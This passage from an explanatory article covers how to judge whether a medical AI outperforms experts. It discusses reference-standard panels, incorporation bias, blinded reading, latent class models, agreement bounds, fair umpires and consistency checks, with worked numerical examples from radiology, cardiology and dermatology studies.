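These figures measure whether a second panel would give the same answer, not whether the answer is correct. But when two panels disagree about nodules as often as these did, an AI's score depends heavily on which panel supplied the labels.

Discussion can also uncover disease that a vote misses. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease. The specialists first graded alone, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they agreed. The final grade differed from the majority vote on 113 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade. It was more severe on 97 of them and less severe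 on 16.

For disease of at least moderate severity, the specialists' first readings had sensitivities of 74% to 82% against the final grades, and their majority vote had 88.1%. If their errors had been independent, the vote's sensitivity would have been about 87%. Real readers share errors, which should have made it lower. It was probably higher because the same three specialists set the final grades and discussed only their disagreements. If all three missed disease in a photograph, the final grade was healthy and the miss didn't lower anyone's measured sensitivity.

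The choice between voting and discussion also affected the AI's scores. An older version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.952 against the majority vote but 0.942 against the discussed grades. The improved version scored 0.986 against both. Using the vote therefore understated the AI's improvement.

### What the panel sees and what stays hidden

Giving a panel more information helps more than adding members, because the information can expose errors that everyone who reads the original image would share. Bertens and colleagues found that about a quarter of panels used what happened to the patient later. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a July 2026 study, radiologists used CT scans to decide whether each patient had a nodule, a fracture or any of five other findings. They then judged whether each finding was visible on the ordinary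 chest X-ray that the AI had read.

The second judgement helps explain the AI's misses, but it is again limited by what human readers can see. If researchers excluded every finding that radiologists considered invisible, they would remove the cases in which an AI could prove that it detects more than radiologists do.

Some information given to a panel favours the doctors being compared with the AI. In *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, two or three paediatricians judged whether each child had a bacterial infection. When there were only two, the discharge diagnosis counted as the third vote. That may be reasonable for evaluating a blood test, but in a comparison with the children's own doctors, it would give those doctors a vote on their own accuracy. Even without a vote, an earlier opinion can influence a panel. In *Performance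 of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, the three chest radiologists who set the standard could see the original radiology report but not the AI's results. Seeing the report would have made them poor judges of whether the AI was better than the radiologist who wrote it.

A panel that sees the AI's output can introduce incorporation bias in the AI's favor. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 study of blood clots in the lungs, accepted any answer on which the AI and the radiology report agreed. Reviewers looked only at the disagreements and could see both answers. If the AI and the report both missed a clot, both were therefore counted as having correctly ruled it out.

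Bertens and colleagues describe a panel that decides first without the result of the index test, here the AI, and then again with it. Only two of the 81 studies did this. The first decision can serve as the standard because the AI did not influence it, and comparing the two decisions shows how often the AI's answer changes the experts' minds. They might change their minds because the AI found something they had overlooked, or merely because they deferred to it. Researchers could tell these apart by adding some deliberately false AI marks and counting how many the panel accepts.

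### When a panel outranks the comparators

The 2018 study *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* used a panel only slightly stronger than the doctors it compared with the AI. Three chest specialists with an average of 15 years' experience labelled 420 X-rays by majority vote. The comparison doctors were six radiologists with an average of 12 years' experience and three senior trainees. Both groups read the same images without information about the patients, so the vote could correct little beyond individual slips.

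Krause and colleagues' panel had a bigger advantage. Its members were retina specialists who reported working more precisely than they would in everyday practice, while the main comparators were three general ophthalmologists. Judged against the panel's grades, the AI had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% for moderate or worse disease. The ophthalmologists had sensitivities of about 75% and specificities of 97.5% to 99.1%. The researchers concluded that the AI was roughly on par with the ophthalmologists.

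But the panel had refined the grade definitions during its discussions, and the researchers had tuned the AI on 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded by the same procedure. The AI therefore had a chance to learn how such panels decide borderline cases, which is an advantage over anyone it was compared with who had no similar practice.

A panel has the greatest advantage when the comparators have to search a large amount of data and the panel only has to judge what is found. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, compared an AI with technicians who check the recordings of portable heart monitors. The 14,606 patients had worn a monitor for 14 days on average, and a dangerous rhythm might last only a few seconds. A technician can easily overlook it, but a cardiologist who sees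 the half-minute containing it is much more likely to recognise it.

The researchers selected 5,235 strips of 34 seconds each, including rhythms that the AI, a technician or both had flagged. They also included normal rhythms and unreadable recordings, so that the panels would not assume every strip contained something serious. Seventeen panels of three doctors, mostly cardiologists, labelled each heartbeat without knowing why a strip had been chosen, and resolved disagreements by consensus.

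| Critical rhythm disturbances | AI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of positive findings that were correct | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

The AI missed far fewer dangerous rhythms but raised more false alarms. The difference was largest for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Only 27% of the AI's positive findings for it were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians'.

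The panels never saw dangerous rhythms that both the AI and the technician had missed, so both measured sensitivities are too high. The AI's lead remains, for the same reason that biopsying everyone whom either of two readers flags gives a fair ratio of their sensitivities. The strips also showed the AI's marks for the location of each heartbeat, though not its type. These marks could have influenced the panels, but the panels could correct them, and on the events that technicians had missed, 98% of the marks matched those of the technicians' own software.

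The comparison is also limited because the technicians worked between 2016 and 2019 with older software, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. The study is still good evidence that this AI misses fewer dangerous rhythms than technicians do in routine practice. It can't show that the AI is better than cardiologists, because cardiologists decided which answers were correct.

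### Judging the work without knowing whose it is

Experts who know that an answer came from an AI may judge it more harshly or more leniently. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) hid the source of the answers. The trial concerned the ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Sonographers, who perform heart ultrasounds, usually trace the chamber first, and a cardiologist then corrects the tracing.

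The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 ultrasound studies to a first tracing by the AI or by a sonographer. Ten cardiologists then made the final assessment without knowing which they had received. The AI could have traced every heartbeat, but the researchers showed the cardiologists only one so that its tracing would look like a sonographer's.

The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI's studies and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The blinding worked fairly well. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly 32% of the time, guessed wrong 24% of the time and were unsure the rest of the time. The AI's lead was largest when they were unsure, so favouritism is unlikely to explain it.

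The first tracing still influenced the cardiologists, however, even though its source was hidden. Their final figure differed from it by an average of 2.8 points in the AI group and 3.8 in the sonographer group, but differed from an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same ultrasound by 6.3 and 7.2 points. He and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen.

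Anchoring affected both groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the cardiologists corrected the AI less. They may have done so because its mistakes were harder to notice, or because they would have made the same ones. The final figures in the AI group were closer to earlier readings by cardiologists who had not seen the AI's tracing, which is some reassurance. The trial shows that cardiologists preferred the AI's work when they judged it blind. To show that the AI's measurements were closer to the truth, researchers would need a different way of measuring the heart, such as MRI.

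*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, an August 2026 review, describes a later test of 23 heart measurements in 602 ultrasound studies. The AI's measurements were closer to those of each of three human readers than the readers' measurements were to one another.

### When the experts remain split

Discussion does not always produce agreement, and in some specialties experts usually disagree. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), each dermatologist on a panel of three gave up to three possible diagnoses, and the researchers combined these by a form of voting. The combined lists were more reproducible than those of individual dermatologists, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.62, but lists from different panels were still far from identical.

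Disagreement among panel members can hide an AI's weakness. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports how often an AI and dermatologists included the panel's diagnosis among their first three suggestions. In one of the two data sets, when the panel was unanimous, dermatologists did so in 92% of cases and the AI in 82%. When all three panel members disagreed, which happened in 41% of cases, the figures were 62% and 63%. A study of only those cases would have found the AI as good as a dermatologist.

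*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. If 60% of experts favour the majority answer on each case, another expert from the same group will match it 60% of the time on average. Someone who tosses a coin will match it 50% of the time, so the expert scores only 10 percentage points higher than someone guessing. If 90% of experts favour the majority answer, the difference grows to 40 points.

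Elangovan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3 with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. One task was to recognise medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. When the five labellers were unanimous, the three radiologists were right 98% of the time and Gemini 72%. When the labellers split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%.

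This is a good way to expose a false claim that an AI matches experts, but it can't establish that an AI is better. On cases where the panel is unanimous, competent experts already score close to 100%, so an AI can do little more than tie. The panel may also be unanimous and wrong. In a second data set, of 201,079 German mammograms, the researchers had no separate radiologist to compare with the AI, so they used one of the opinions that had formed the label. Where both original radiologists had agreed, that opinion was bound to match the label, so it scored 100%, while the AI scored 58%.

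Another approach is to score the AI against the whole spread of expert opinion instead of a single label. If three of five dermatologists diagnose melanoma and two diagnose a harmless mole, an AI that answers "melanoma" gets 0.6 of a mark. Suppose the experts split three to two on every case in a test, and the AI gives the majority diagnosis in 90% of cases and the minority diagnosis in the rest. It scores 90% against the majority labels but 58% against the spread of opinion (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

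Dermatologists often give a ranked list of diagnoses, which *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) converts into a "plausibility" for each diagnosis. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) also account for the uncertainty of asking only a few experts. A three-to-two vote for melanoma could come from a profession that is evenly divided or one that strongly favours melanoma. Their method generates many plausible divisions of opinion, scores the AI against each, and averages the results. They found that using the usual single label made dermatology AI look better than the evidence justified.

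Keeping the panel's spread of opinion, instead of a single label, also stops a study from rewarding unjustified confidence. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that single labels favour models that happen to match them over models that give realistic probabilities. It points to versions of common measures, including the area under the ROC curve, that work with uncertain labels.

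But if three of five experts vote for melanoma, that does not mean the patient has a 60% chance of having it. An AI that could tell which experts were right should get full marks on every case, but this method would give it only some of them.

In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020) evaluate models without using a correct answer. Their ratio compares how much a model disagrees with experts to how much the experts disagree with one another. On two medical imaging tasks, they concluded that their models outperformed even the best experts.

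That conclusion depends on the experts' errors being largely independent. If each expert is right on 85% of scans and their errors are independent, two experts disagree on 25.5% of scans. A perfect AI disagrees with each of them on only 15%, so it correctly looks better than they are. Now suppose each expert is still right on 85% of scans but, as in the voting example, 10% of scans mislead all of them, and their remaining errors are independent. Two experts then disagree on only 9.4% of scans, while the perfect AI still disagrees with each of them on 15%, so it looks worse than they are. An AI that is wrong only on the misleading scans disagrees with each expert on just 5% and appears to surpass them. The same caution applies to the AI that disagreed with heart specialists less than they disagreed with one another.

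All these methods require each expert's separate answer, which researchers do not always keep. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists, leaving each dermatologist out of the panel in turn. The public data set it used had merged the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list for each case. The researchers could reconstruct separate answers for only 78 of the 318 suitable cases, so they had to leave out the other 240. The dermatologists had been less confident and had agreed less on the 78 cases than on the 240.

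## Estimating accuracy when no better standard exists

Sometimes researchers have no tissue samples, no useful follow-up, and no panel that knows more than the experts they want to test. They can still estimate whether an AI is better than those experts, but only by making assumptions about the errors in the labels.

The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues sorts the methods into four groups. One is for studies in which only some patients receive the gold standard, as when some biopsies are missing. The other three are for studies with no gold standard. The first of these corrects for a label whose error rates are known, the second combines several imperfect tests, and the third includes other approaches, such as measuring agreement. The review recommends measuring agreement only for exploratory work alongside other methods. The table covers the main options, including three from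 outside the review.

| Method | What researchers need | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic correction | The label's sensitivity and specificity from an earlier study | Those figures hold for the new patients, and the AI and the label make independent errors |
| Composite standard | Two or more other tests and a rule for combining them | The rule classifies nearly everyone correctly |
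| Latent class model | Usually three or more tests on the same patients | The tests make independent errors, or the model describes correctly how they share them |
| Agreement bounds | Separate answers from several experts | Where the experts' label is wrong, the AI is right more often than it repeats the mistake |
| Fair umpire | A later event or another test for discordant cases | The umpire favours neither side |
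| Consistency checks | Cases whose correct answers must be related | The relation really holds |

### Correcting for known error rates

In the earlier example, an expert with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity labelled 125 of 1,000 patients as having cancer. A perfect AI flagged 100 patients, 80 of whom had that label, so its apparent sensitivity was 64% (80 of 125). Suppose researchers know the expert's error rates from an earlier study but not which patients have cancer.

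If *D* patients have cancer, the expert should label 80% of them and 5% of everyone else as having it. So 0.80*D* + 0.05(1,000 − *D*) = 125, which gives *D* = 100. By the same reasoning, if *x* of the 100 patients the AI flagged have cancer, then 0.80*x* + 0.05(100 − *x*) = 80, and *x* is also 100. The AI's corrected sensitivity is *x* ÷ *D*, or 100%.

Staquet, Rozencweig and Lee published this correction in 1981. In a 2021 paper, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared it with a later method by Brenner, using simulated patients. When errors were independent, the 1981 correction recovered the new test's true accuracy whether that test was better or worse than the standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues recommend using more than 200 patients if the new test is better. Brenner's method did worse than no correction.

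Correcting for errors in the standard can greatly change a test's estimated accuracy. In a study that used cell samples to look for precancer in patients with HIV, the correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. The researchers assumed that the standard, a small biopsy, had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%.

When a disease is rare, however, the correction requires very precise error rates. If the earlier study had estimated the expert's specificity at 94% instead of 95%, the perfect AI's corrected sensitivity would be 114%, and with an estimate of 96% it would be 89%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn of impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients have the condition.

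Correcting for errors in the reference standard gave impossible results in real data on two fluorescence devices that detect tooth decay in children. The standard was an examiner's visual inspection. For deep decay, which the examiner saw in about 5% of teeth, the devices' corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. For early decay, the correction implied that 120% of the teeth were decayed. The examiner had labelled 92% of them as decayed, but an inspection with the assumed sensitivity of 79.6% should label only about 80% even if every tooth is decayed. The examiner's assumed error rates came from other studies and evidently didn't fit these teeth.

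Shared errors can produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible, which researchers are less likely to notice than an impossible one. Suppose a second expert is exactly as accurate as the labeller, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors overlap by a quarter of the maximum possible amount. The correction gives this expert a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 97.2%. An AI with the same accuracy and overlap would look far better than the experts while being no better. At half the maximum overlap, the corrected sensitivity rises to an impossible 119%.

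*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) extends the algebra to tests that people have to interpret, where the interpreters' inconsistency also affects the scores. The label's error rates still have to come from at least one comparison of similar labels with a better standard, because no formula can supply them.

### Combining several tests into one standard

Researchers can also build a *composite standard* by applying a fixed rule to several imperfect tests. To avoid incorporation bias, they should leave out both the AI and the experts being compared with it.

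The choice of rule for combining two tests matters a great deal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (Broemeling, 2011) describes the two simplest rules. One classifies a patient as ill if either test is positive, and the other only if both are.

Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, make independent errors, and are used on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. If patients are labeled as having cancer when either test is positive, 96 of the people with cancer get the label, but so do about 88 healthy people. A perfect AI scored against these labels has an apparent sensitivity of 52%, lower than the 64% it had against a single expert. If both tests must be positive, only 64 of the people with cancer get the label, but only about two healthy people do, so the AI's apparent sensitivity is 97%. Because the rule affects the AI's score this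 much, researchers should choose it before they see the AI's results.

A composite standard also can't show that a new test is better than the composite. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, give the example of a urine test for pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The usual standard combines attempts to grow the bacterium from blood, sputum and other samples. If the urine test detects a real infection but the bacterium doesn't grow from any of those samples, the result counts as a false alarm. A 2013 review of 27 studies used a latent class model instead, and estimated that the urine test was more sensitive than the composite standard.

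### How a latent class model works with three tests

A latent class model treats each patient's true status as latent, or unobserved, and estimates the accuracy of every test at once from how often the tests agree. The model does not assume that any test is correct, so in principle the AI can have the highest estimated accuracy.

Suppose an AI and two radiologists, A and B, read the scans of the same 1,000 patients. The AI has a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and the radiologists each have 80% and 95%. All three make independent errors. The researchers know none of this and see only the second column of this table:

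| Who flagged the patient | Patients | Patients with cancer, as the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 58 | 58 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 31 | 29 |
| The AI only | 28 | 4 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 9 | 6 |
| One radiologist only | 86 | 3 |
| Nobody | 788 | 0 |

Three yes-or-no tests can give eight patterns of answers (the table merges the patterns for A and B). The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them determine the eighth. Three tests are enough because there are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Two tests provide only three independent shares for five unknowns.

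*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) shows how to estimate accuracy from the patterns. If errors are independent, only disease can make two tests agree more often than chance. Each radiologist flags 125 of every 1,000 patients, so by chance they would both flag 125 × 125 ÷ 1,000 = 15.6. They both flag 66.2, an excess of 50.6 per 1,000, or 0.0506. The AI's excess agreement with each radiologist is 0.0587.

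Each excess equals *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the two tests' Youden's indexes, where *p* is the prevalence. The rest is algebra:

1. Multiply the AI's excess with A by its excess with B, and divide by the excess between A and B. The radiologists' indexes cancel out, leaving *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the AI's index. Here that is 0.0681.
2. Find the prevalence from the three-way association, which measures how far the number of patients all three flagged departs from what the individual and pairwise totals predict. Its square, divided by the product of the three pairwise excesses, equals (1 − 2*p*)² ÷ *p*(1 − *p*). Here that is 7.11, so *p* is 10%. (A prevalence of 90% also fits, but only if all three tests are worse than guessing.)
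3. Divide 0.0681 by 0.1 × 0.9 and take the square root. The AI's Youden's index is 0.87.
4. The AI flags 11.7% of all patients, which must equal its false-alarm rate plus *p* times its index, or 8.7%. The false-alarm rate is therefore 3%, the specificity 97% and the sensitivity 90%.

The model has recovered the true values without any correct labels. With more tests, software estimates the unknowns by trying values until the predicted patterns match the observed ones.

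*Bayesian* versions also use outside information about how accurate each test is, such as earlier studies or expert opinion. With this information, the analysis can work with only two tests, even though the patterns in their results wouldn't be enough on their own. In one of Broemeling's examples, adding expert opinion narrowed the uncertainty around two tests' accuracy. But in a comparison between an AI and experts, including an opinion that experts are accurate would partly decide the result.

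### When the experts share errors

The calculation above depends on independent errors, and radiologists who read the same scan share some of theirs. Suppose A and B are exactly as accurate as before, but their errors overlap by half the maximum, as in the earlier example of two experts. The AI's errors are still independent of theirs. The radiologists now both flag 95.6 patients instead of 66.2, and the same four steps give very different estimates:

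| | True sensitivity and specificity | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if the radiologists share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90%, 97% | 90%, 97% | 69%, 96% |
| Each radiologist | 80%, 95% | 80%, 95% | 90%, 98% |

The ranking has reversed because the radiologists agree with each other more than either agrees with the AI, and the model attributes all agreement to disease status. It therefore counts as cancer much of what both radiologists flag, and as healthy tissue much of what both miss. In effect, the experts' consensus has become the correct answer again, though nobody chose it as the standard.

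The researchers could not detect this error from the data. Seven unknowns can match seven figures exactly, so the wrong estimates fit the observed patterns as well as the right ones did. If the AI had learned the radiologists' habits and shared their errors, the model could overestimate the accuracy of all three. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, warns that the model overestimates both sensitivity and specificity when errors are positively correlated across all the tests.

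That study also defends the assumption of independence, because it found no convincing evidence that different laboratory methods make correlated errors. This defence is reasonable for tests that work in different ways, but much weaker for people and software reading the same image.

Researchers can let the model account for errors that tests share. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, published in 2026, describes two common ways to do this. One adds a term for each pair of tests that may share errors. The other adds a hidden feature of the patient, such as how advanced the disease is, that affects several tests at once. Both require more than three tests, or outside information, because three tests provide only enough data to fit a model with independent errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, a 2025 study,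 compared four algorithms that search patients' records. It first assumed that their errors were independent, then allowed some pairs to share errors, such as the algorithm based on diagnosis codes and the one based on radiology.

But researchers must choose the right kind of sharing to add. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong kind biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, the usual statistical checks may not reveal which model is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a 2021 paper on tests for a parasitic disease, reports that identifying the right model is typically very difficult even with ten tests, which is more than most studies could run.

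Establishing the correct diagnosis for a few patients improves accuracy estimates more than refining the statistical model does. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd found that having a gold standard for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to how the model assumed errors were shared. In a chest X-ray study, this could mean giving a CT scan to a random sample of patients, including some whom neither the AI nor the radiologists flagged.

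Models of this general type can work with human readers. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) compared one model's estimates for readers of elbow X-rays with follow-up results. When the readers were highly competent, the model correctly estimated both their competence and the diagnoses, even if the readers were biased. But a study comparing experts with an AI can't assume that the experts are highly competent.

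### Setting limits from agreement alone

Xu and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the experts' average accuracy and a lower bound on the AI's, rather than estimating either exactly. If the AI's lower bound is above the experts' upper bound, the AI is more accurate than the average expert.

How often experts agree with one another limits how accurate they can be. Two experts agree whenever both are right about a yes-or-no diagnosis. If each is right 90% of the time, and they tend to be right on the same cases, they must agree on at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of cases. So experts who agree on 81% of cases can be right at most about 90% of the time. In general, the ceiling on their accuracy is approximately the square root of the average agreement between pairs.

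The approximate ceiling can be slightly too low if some experts are better than others. Suppose two of three experts are always right and the third is right 70% of the time. Their average accuracy is 90%, but the approximate ceiling is 89.4%. The strict ceiling avoids this by also pairing each expert with themselves, which always gives 100% agreement. Three experts who agree with one another 81% of the time form three self-pairs and six ordered pairs of different experts. Their average agreement is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 9 = 0.873, so the strict ceiling is its square root, 93.5%. The two ceilings get closer as the number of experts grows.

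The floor on the AI's accuracy is how often it agrees with the experts' combined label, such as their majority vote. An AI that agrees with the majority 93% of the time is above the approximate ceiling of 90% but below the strict one of 93.5%. Whether a paper could call the AI superhuman would therefore depend on which ceiling it reported.

Shared errors make the ceiling safer, because experts who make the same mistakes agree more often, which raises the ceiling. But shared errors make the floor less safe. The AI's accuracy rises above its agreement score when it is right and the label is wrong, and falls below it when the AI repeats the label's mistakes. The floor therefore holds only if the AI is right on at least half of the cases that the label gets wrong, which may not be true of an AI trained on the experts' labels.

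For example, suppose three annotators read 1,000 scans. All three are right on 715, two are right on 165, and only one is right on 120. They agree with one another 81% of the time, and their average accuracy is 86.5%. The majority label is wrong on the 120 scans that only one annotator read correctly. Suppose an AI trained on such labels repeats all 120 mistakes and makes 70 of its own. It agrees with the majority label on 93% of scans but is right on only 81%. By the approximate comparison, it would count as better than the average annotator, although its accuracy is more than five points lower.

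This AI fails the strict ceiling, but a slightly better imitator would pass. An imitator that made only 40 mistakes of its own would agree with the label 96% of the time and pass both ceilings, though its true accuracy would be 84%.

Xu and colleagues tested their two assumptions by asking ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape in 100 computer-generated pictures, and both assumptions held. This was an easy test for the lower bound on AI accuracy, though, because the AI models had trained on generated pictures with known contents and so could not have learned the workers' mistakes.

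They then applied the method to language tasks with no known answers. In one, five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The strict ceiling on their average accuracy was 90.4%, and a 2020 model agreed with their combined label 91.9% of the time. This is above the ceiling, but the model had trained on labels of the same kind, so it may have learned mistakes that many annotators made.

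With fewer cases, the floor also has to be lowered further. Under the statistical rule Xu and colleagues use, researchers who want 97.5% confidence in the floor must lower it by about six points with 500 scans, compared with 1.4 points with 10,000. They must adjust the ceiling separately.

A more basic problem is that a screening program can pass this comparison without finding any cancers. If 1% of patients have cancer, a program that calls everyone cancer-free is right 99% of the time. Suppose three independent radiologists, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, label these patients by majority vote. The program agrees with their label 98.4% of the time, which is above the radiologists' strict ceiling of 96.7%. It passes, and it is in fact more accurate overall than the average radiologist. The comparison is useful only if overall accuracy is what matters, which is seldom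 true in medicine.

Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining true labels for a small set of cases to check the assumptions. That set should include cases on which the AI and the experts agree, because the mistakes that invalidate the floor occur in those cases.

### Asking which answer better predicts what happens

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest comparing the consequences of two tests instead of estimating their accuracy. They focus on cases where the tests disagree, since patients who get the same answer from both can't show which is better. A "fair umpire" then settles the disagreements. It doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones without favouring either test.

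Suppose an AI flags 100 patients whom the experts don't, and the experts flag another 100 whom the AI doesn't. Unknown to the researchers, 60 of the AI's patients and 30 of the experts' have the disease. The researchers compare the two groups using a blood test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. It will be positive in 46 of the AI's patients and 28 of the experts'. The difference shrinks from 30 to 18, but the AI is still correctly ahead.

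Another radiologist reading the same scans could replace the blood test as umpire. If this radiologist recognises 90% of the cases the experts found but only 30% of those they missed, and still clears 90% of healthy people, the radiologist will support 22 of the AI's flags and 34 of the experts', so the experts score higher. The problem is that the radiologist makes the same mistakes as the experts, not that the radiologist is less accurate than the blood test.

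Glasziou and colleagues allow several kinds of umpire, including other tests, prognosis, response to treatment, and exposure to a cause of the disease. For a lung disease caused by asbestos, researchers could check whether the patients flagged only by the AI had worked with asbestos more often than those flagged only by the experts. Work history would be a fair umpire if neither the AI nor the experts had access to it when making their diagnoses.

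Researchers have compared an AI's prostate cancer grades with pathologists' grades by checking which better predicted who died. This comparison is fair only if neither set of grades influenced treatment, or if the study accounts for that influence. Measuring response to treatment can avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign patients flagged only by the AI to either treatment or usual care, and do the same for patients flagged only by the experts. If treatment helps the first group but not the second, the AI's answer is more useful, regardless of the existing standard.

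This approach resembles *discrepancy analysis*, which the 2019 review advises against. There, researchers also send discordant cases to another test, but they use the results to correct the labels and recalculate the AI's accuracy. They never recheck cases where the AI and the label agree, so the corrections can raise the AI's score but never lower it. If an AI agrees with the label on 90% of cases and researchers settle the rest by tossing a coin, its accuracy rises to about 95%. If a fair umpire's verdicts were coin tosses, they would support the AI and the experts equally often and show no difference between them.

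### Looking for contradictions

Even without a standard or an umpire, researchers can sometimes show that an AI's answers can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related. For example, a forecaster that gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

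"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It compared the program's evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules, such as a board with no pawns before and after rotation. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of these boards. In one real game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at zero after Black played the move the program had recommended. A system can therefore outperform every human and still make errors that an amateur can recognise.

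Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the suspect's record was made worse. We can see that something is wrong without knowing the right decision in any of these cases.

A medical version could check whether an AI changes its diagnosis when a scan is slightly brighter, or gives a lower risk of cancer when a tumour is larger and everything else is the same. But few medical rules are as strict as those of chess. For example, flipping a chest X-ray from left to right puts the heart on the wrong side, as in a rare condition, so an AI that changes its diagnosis may be correct.

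Passing the checks is weak evidence of accuracy. A program that calls every patient healthy never contradicts itself, and an AI that has learned the experts' mistakes can repeat them with perfect consistency. The number of contradictions found also depends on how hard researchers look. In the chess program, a search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, its answers to those pairs became more consistent, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent.

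## Running a fair comparison between the AI and the experts

Even with a good reference standard, a study can favour one side through its choice of experts, patients or cut-off. Researchers can prevent most of this bias by writing down the plan for the whole comparison before they see any results.

### Stating the claim

The claim that "AI outperforms doctors" is too vague to test. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024) criticises such claims because they often lack specificity, context and evidence. A testable claim specifies the experts, the task, the patients and how large a difference would count. One example is "Among women attending routine screening, the AI at its standard cut-off flags more breast cancers than a single screening radiologist, and wrongly flags at most 10% more women." Many papers are less explicit. *Has the quality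 of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found that only 42% of 66 articles in the journal *Radiology* stated their objectives and hypotheses, although the share rose from 31% in 2015 to 59% in 2019.

The choice of experts alone can change the result of the comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* covers 15,356 German women screened in 2023 and 2024. An AI and two radiologists from a group of ten read each mammogram. If any of them flagged a woman, a consensus meeting decided whether she needed further tests. The tests found 115 cancers.

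| Reader | Cancers flagged | Other women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 102 | 1,121 |
| One radiologist (average of ten) | 88 | 799 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,298 |

The AI flagged more cancers than the average radiologist but three fewer than the pairs of radiologists that the German programme uses. So the study supports a claim that this AI finds more cancers than one radiologist, but not that it finds more than German screening already does. The AI also raised 40% more false alarms than the average radiologist, who might have found more cancers too by flagging more women.

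Even "one radiologist" can be ambiguous. In the 2024 study *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the radiologists who read each mammogram second were more experienced than those who read it first, and did better on every measure of accuracy. An AI could therefore outperform the first readers but not the second.

### Fixing the rules in advance

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends that a protocol state the hypothesis, the measures of accuracy, the result that will count as success and the statistical analysis. The protocol should also justify the number of patients and readers. The guidance covers software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, but most of its advice also suits AI that works alone.

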